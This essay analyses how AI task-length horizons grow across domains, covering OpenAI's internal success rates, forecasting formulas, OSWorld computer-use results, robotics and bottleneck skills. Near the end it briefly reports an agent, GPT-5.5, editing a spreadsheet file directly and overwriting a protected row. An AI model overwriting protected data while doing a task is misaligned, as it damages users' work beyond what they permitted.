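The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's recent software trend. The 80% horizon barely grew because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 80% horizon was two doublings below the 50% horizon in March and three below by October, and this wider gap cancelled most of the improvement.

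This is rough arithmetic. The 80% horizons are extrapolations to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter group, and they depend heavily on the slope. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the slope would have been the same as in March, and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes.

Fitting one slope to both months instead gives a slope of about 0.58, with both horizons doubling every 3.5 months. The 80% horizon then rises from about 7 to 28 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian prefer a shared slope for METR's tasks, but nobody has shown that it suits OpenAI's work.

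Naam's estimate of 16 minutes matches the flatter curve for October, and his figure before adjustment was even lower, so the fall in the slope may well be real. If it is, Naam is right that reliable performance on OpenAI's tasks has improved slowly. But agents now complete much longer tasks about half the time, so this doesn't show that AI in general is improving slowly at this work.

#### What could flatten the curve

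Models fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or broken tools. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible for these reasons. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on about 94% of the others. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, the impossible tasks make its 80% horizon about five times shorter, but its 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter.

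Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the low level that Naam found. But if their share stays at 15%, the 80% horizon still doubles as often as the 50% horizon, so they can't explain why the 80% horizon grew more slowly.

Progress can be uneven across kinds of work. Suppose 70% of tasks are easy to check and 30% require judgment, with a slope of 1 for each kind. An early model has a horizon of one hour on the checkable tasks and 15 minutes on the judgment tasks. A later model's horizon is eight hours on the checkable tasks but still 15 minutes on the judgment tasks.

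The 50% horizon across all tasks rises from 41 minutes to about 4.3 hours, or 2.7 doublings. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 22 minutes, or 0.8 doublings. The model can reach 50% almost entirely through the checkable tasks, but to reach 80% it must also do fairly well on the hard-to-check tasks, so its weaker performance on those limits the 80% horizon.

OpenAI's results could have the same cause, since success rates differed so much between types of work. But the work with low success rates may not be hard to check. Agents might instead lack access to the right systems, or developers might not have trained them for some kinds of code.

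A change in what researchers delegate could also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers tend to give them harder work, and the estimated length of a task doesn't capture all of its difficulty. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at public prices, rose 62% between September and October. If many of the new tasks were hard for their length, success rates understate how fast the agents improved.

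METR's suite avoids this problem because every model attempts the same well-specified tasks. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, although individual models can differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, an 11-fold difference. Claude Mythos Preview, a few months later, had horizons of at least 16 hours and about four hours, a difference of at least fourfold, which is compatible with the usual range of four to six.

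So the benchmark data don't show a lasting divergence like the one OpenAI's figures suggest. To find what caused the divergence in its figures, OpenAI would need to report monthly success rates by both type and length of task. If checkability is responsible, the curves of success rate against task length should keep moving towards longer tasks for easily scored work, without becoming much flatter, and should move more slowly for judgment-heavy work.

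## What follows for forecasting a lagging domain

A domain with a short time horizon usually has few benchmarks and only a year or two of results, so forecasters tend to use the growth rate from software. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the measured rates are similar across domains. For computer use, there are now enough results to check a 2025 forecast made this way.

### The constant-lag forecast

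The simplest forecast assumes that the lagging domain's horizon grows as fast as the leading one's. The lagging domain then stays behind by a fixed amount of time:

lag = doubling time × log₂(leading horizon ÷ lagging horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons. In 2025, the software horizon was 40 to 100 times as long as the computer-use horizon. At four months per doubling, the formula gives a lag of 21 to 27 months, in line with METR's estimate of about two years. The history of software suggests a similar lag, since GPT-4, the first model with a software horizon above two minutes, came out in March 2023, two years before computer use was at about that level.

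When the ratio between two domains' horizons is fixed, the lag in time stays constant only if the doubling time does. A 50-fold gap equals about 40 months at seven months per doubling but only 23 at four. If something speeds up both domains equally, the ratio stays the same and the lag shrinks. If the lagging domain instead repeats the leader's history two years late, it grows at the leader's earlier, slower rate for a while, and the ratio increases during that time. A general capability implies a constant ratio, and so do shared inputs that help both domains equally.

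Errors in the horizons matter less. At four months per doubling, even the 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler considered for METR's software horizons would change the estimated lag by only about five months.

### How much depends on the borrowed rate

Suppose a domain has a horizon of two minutes. A 40-hour working week is 1,200 times as long, or 10.2 doublings away. The table shows how long the domain would take to reach horizons of eight hours and 40 hours at three of the measured rates.

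| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Eight-hour day | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Software since 2024 | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 7 months | Software, 2019–2025 | 4.6 years | 6 years |
| 20 months | Tesla's driving software | 13 years | 17 years |

Choosing seven months instead of four delays the 40-hour week by 2.6 years, far more than a twofold error in the starting horizon would.

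METR suggested in 2025 that domains with horizons of seconds to minutes might reach days to weeks within five years. A domain starting at two minutes would need a doubling time of at most 7.6 months to reach one working day in that period, and at most 5.9 months to reach a working week. Software's recent rate is fast enough for both, but its older rate is fast enough only for the working day.

The recent rate is probably the better guide for forecasts of about a year. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, although METR wasn't confident in that conclusion. The older rate deserves more weight in forecasts of five years or more, because growth in compute may slow and the boost from reinforcement learning may fade.

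### Partial pooling

Forecasters don't have to choose between a domain's own trend and the average of other domains. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, takes a weighted average of the two and gives more weight to the more precise one:

pooled rate = (own rate ÷ e² + average rate ÷ s²) ÷ (1 ÷ e² + 1 ÷ s²)

Here e is the standard error of the domain's own rate, and s is the standard deviation of the true rates across domains. When s is large, the average rate is weak evidence about any one domain's rate.

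Suppose, using invented numbers, that horizons in other domains double three times a year on average, with a spread (s) of 1.5. The lagging domain's rate, estimated from its own data, is one doubling a year, with an error (e) of 1. The domain's own rate gets a weight of 1 and the average a weight of 0.44, so the pooled rate is about 1.6 doublings a year, a doubling time of 7.4 months.

A domain with these numbers and a two-minute horizon would reach a 40-hour horizon in about 10 years at its own rate, 3.4 years at the average rate and 6.3 years at the pooled rate. The pooled rate is still very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.83, so an 80% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 doublings a year, which gives a forecast of about 4 to 19 years.

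As the domain's own data improve, the average has less effect on the pooled rate. If more results cut the error to 0.25, the pooled rate falls to 1.05, almost the domain's own estimate. If the domain has only a few months of data and the error is therefore 3, the pooled rate is 2.6.

Pooling doublings per year is better than pooling doubling times, because a domain that isn't improving has a rate of zero but an infinite doubling time, which would make any average infinite. The spread must also be that of the true rates, which vary less than measured rates because measured rates include measurement error. If the measured rates have a spread of 1.5 and a typical error of 1, the true spread is √(1.5² − 1²), or about 1.1. Using 1.1 instead of 1.5 raises the pooled rate in the example from 1.6 to 1.9.

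#### When not to pool

Pooling a domain with others makes sense only if forecasters have no reason, before looking at its data, to expect it to improve faster or slower than the rest. Tesla's driving software doesn't meet this condition, because it isn't built on the language models behind the other trends.

Progress in chess was a poor guide to when AI would surpass humans at Go, because the programs were separate systems and Go has far more possible positions. METR notes that a chess program surpassed the best humans in 1997, but Go programs didn't until 2016. Chess would also have been a poor guide to work in general. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that AI already had time horizons of hours or days at chess in the early 1990s.

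Pooling also fails when task length barely affects difficulty, as with video, because the domain then has no meaningful time horizon. And if people built benchmarks mainly where they expected progress, the average rate of progress is too high for a domain without a benchmark. Pooling can't correct this because the slow domains are missing from the data.

### Forecasts under the four explanations

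The four explanations for similar doubling times imply different forecasts. In the table below, software starts with a 100-minute horizon that doubles every four months, and the lagging domain starts with a two-minute horizon. The other rates are only illustrations.

| Explanation | Lagging domain's doubling time | Its horizon after two years | Gap to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months | 2.1 hours | 50-fold |
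| Shared inputs, some of which don't help the domain | 7 months | 22 minutes | 300-fold |
| Parallel effort, after developers target the domain | 3 months | 8.5 hours | 13-fold |
| Parallel effort, while developers ignore the domain | No growth | 2 minutes | 3,200-fold |
| Benchmark selection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If a general capability drives progress, and a given gain in that capability multiplies the horizon equally in both domains, the natural forecast is that the gap between the domains will stay constant. A forecaster can then use new software results to update the forecast for the lagging domain before anyone has tested the new models there.

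If progress across domains comes from shared inputs, the forecast for a lagging domain depends on which of those inputs help it. If reinforcement learning doesn't help it, software's older seven-month doubling time is the better starting point, and the gap between the domain and software keeps widening even though both improve.

If parallel effort explains the similar rates, the forecast depends mostly on when developers will target the lagging domain. Once they do, the number of years it needs to catch up with software is the gap in doublings divided by the difference in doublings per year. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. If software doubles three times a year and the lagging domain four times, the gap takes 5.6 years to close. If the lagging domain doubles six times a year, it takes 1.9 years.

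Benchmark selection can't be used to forecast progress in a domain without measurements. Where a benchmark exists, a forecast may correctly predict benchmark results but not performance on actual work. Naam argues that this has happened with research tasks at OpenAI. By contrast, Kwa predicted in a discussion of *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that benchmarks closer to economically valuable work would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement.

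### Computer use since March 2025

When METR compared domains in 2025, it couldn't tell whether those with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* forecast that the best OSWorld score would rise from 42.5% in May 2025 to more than 85% by the end of the year.

That forecast was about seven months too early. OSWorld-Verified replaced the original benchmark in July 2025 and fixed more than 300 faults in its tasks, according to gentic.news' *State of AI · 2026* (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, shows a top score of 72.6% at the end of 2025 and no score above 85% until July 2026.

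#### Estimating the slope

Comparing these scores with the constant-lag forecast requires converting them to horizons, and the conversion depends on the slope, β. METR had to use the value of β from software, but a newer benchmark with much longer tasks now allows a rough estimate for computer use.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduces 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first version. In one, the AI system files an expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts to bank charges and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. Each task has an average of 27 checks, and the result must pass all of them for the task to count as complete. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

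Between the two benchmarks, the log-odds of success fall by 2.97 while the typical task length rises by 5.6 doublings. The slope is about 0.53 per doubling, close to the 0.6 that METR assumed. The model's estimated horizon, the task length at which its success rate would cross 50%, is about 16 minutes.

This estimate is rough because two annotators judged the human times for the longer tasks, and some of the fall in success may come from the stricter scoring. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, also notes that Anthropic used its own revised test program for OSWorld-Verified. However, the results within OSWorld 2.0 suggest a similar slope. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes and none of those longer than 163. A logistic curve fitted to all five length groups has a slope of about 0.6 for GPT-5.5 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.7.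 But each model completed only about 15 tasks, so either slope could easily be off by 0.5.

#### Comparing the forecast with the results

The next table converts record scores on OSWorld-Verified to horizons, using a slope of 0.53 and a typical task length of two minutes. Both forecasts start from a horizon of two minutes in March 2025.

| Date | Record score | Estimated horizon | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | Forecast, doubling every 7 months |
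|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 60.8% | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| October 2025 | 69.9% | 6 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| December 2025 | 72.6% | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| May 2026 | 83.6% | 17 minutes | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |
| July 2026 | 90.2% | 36 minutes | 32 minutes | 10 minutes |

The results are much closer to the four-month forecast. Assuming a constant lag would also have predicted the date of an 85% score fairly well. At this slope, going from 42.5% to 85% takes 3.8 doublings, which at four months each is 15 months from May 2025. The forecast of 85% by the end of 2025 required a doubling time of about two months, so in effect it depended on computer use catching up with software.

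The record-setting systems combine models with extra software, such as tools for running code. The December record also relied on choosing the best of ten attempts. Among single models without these aids, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on Yutori's list, 86.0% in August 2026. That score corresponds to a horizon of about 21 minutes and a doubling time of five months since March 2025.

Scores this high also make the conversion unreliable, because the horizon is many times longer than the benchmark's typical task. For example, Claude Opus 5's score of 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified implies a horizon of about 16 minutes. Steel.dev lists an independent test by Snorkel AI, a co-author of OSWorld 2.0, in which the same model completed 31.4% of that benchmark's longer tasks. That score implies a horizon of about 35 minutes, roughly one doubling more.

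Later scores on OSWorld 2.0 are harder to use. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, but Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they can't be converted to a 50% horizon. They also cover only tasks that work offline.

The lag behind software seems to have stayed at about two years. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon of 16 minutes in mid-2026 falls between the software horizons of GPT-4o (May 2024) and the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The best software horizon by mid-2026 was at least 16 hours, so the gap was at least 60-fold, which is within or above METR's original range.

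Computer use has therefore not stagnated, but it shows no clear sign of catching up with software. Developers were working hard on computer use and selling products for it, so a simple version of the parallel-effort explanation would have predicted a smaller gap. But they were also working hard on software, and equal effort in both domains could have kept the gap constant. A general capability or shared inputs would also explain the result. Because computer use tasks are mostly checkable, the successful forecast is only weak evidence about judgment tasks.

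#### The objection in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that horizon trends from software apply only partially to computer use. Of the tasks that people could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the models, and 44% were hard. In one task, the model has to close a pop-up that moves around the screen. A person does this easily, but the model sees only occasional screenshots, so the pop-up has moved by the time the model clicks.

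This shows that the time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI, but not that progress is slower. The average success rate can improve steadily even if many short tasks remain hard. The objection matters more for predicting which tasks AI will be able to do, because a 30-minute horizon for computer use won't mean that a model can handle nearly every five-minute task.

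### Robotics

Robotics seems to have no comparable series of dated horizons. METR collected scores for RLBench, a set of robot tasks, and used the lengths of demonstrations as human completion times, but it didn't report a doubling time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes sudden progress after the release of GPT-6 Astra, but a single jump doesn't give a rate.

The software around the model can also change the results. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an experiment in which giving a robot system a memory of its earlier attempts substantially improved its performance, although the underlying models stayed the same. A useful series would have to keep such conditions fixed or report them.

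Pooling robotics with the language-model domains is more reasonable now that general-purpose models can control robots than it was when each robot relied on a specially trained system. This applies mainly to planning and choosing actions, since a robot's reaction time and mechanical limits may improve at quite different rates.

### The slowest necessary skill

A job usually requires several skills, and AI can do the whole job only when it is good enough at all of them. METR argues that this applies to both AI research and the wider economy, so the date of automation probably depends on progress in the last skills that AI acquires.

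Suppose a job requires writing code, analysing data and operating specialised design software, and that AI needs a horizon of 40 hours in each.

| Skill | Current horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 hours | 4 months | 9 months |
| Analysing data | 1 hour | 4 months | 21 months |
| Operating design software | 2 minutes | 12 months | 10 years |

The average rate is 2.3 doublings a year, and the geometric mean of the horizons is 39 minutes. A forecast from these averages would be that AI could do the whole job in 2.6 years, but it would take 10 years.

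Average forecasts for individual skills can make a job's forecast too early, even if no skill is expected to lag the others. Suppose a job requires ten skills, and AI is expected to reach the necessary level in each after four years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If these dates are independent, AI will reach the necessary level in the last skill after about 6.3 years on average. If one general capability determines all ten dates, AI will reach that level in every skill at the same time, after four years on average. The cause of similar growth rates therefore affects the forecast for a job even when it doesn't change the forecast for any single skill.

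Jobs also often demand far more than 50% reliability. If a job has five independent steps and AI succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes all five only 59% of the time. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* estimates that requiring 99% success would reduce a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings below the 50% horizon. At four months per doubling, requiring 99% success instead of 50% adds about two and a half years to a forecast.

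Some bottlenecks come from missing information rather than missing skills. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that AI often lacks the information to write them, such as what the sender said in an earlier conversation or which opportunities interest them. Longer horizons don't supply that information. Companies would have to record more of what their employees know and give AI systems access to it, which raises privacy and security problems.

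A lagging skill matters less if AI can avoid using it. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 mainly used code and edited files directly, which let it avoid much of the clicking that had limited earlier systems. But this sometimes caused new mistakes. When adding approved purchases to a spreadsheet, for example, it edited the underlying file and overwrote a protected row.

People can also keep doing the slowest part themselves. If that part takes 20% of their working time and AI does the rest without supervision, each person can complete up to five times as much work. Further progress in the other skills can't raise that limit.
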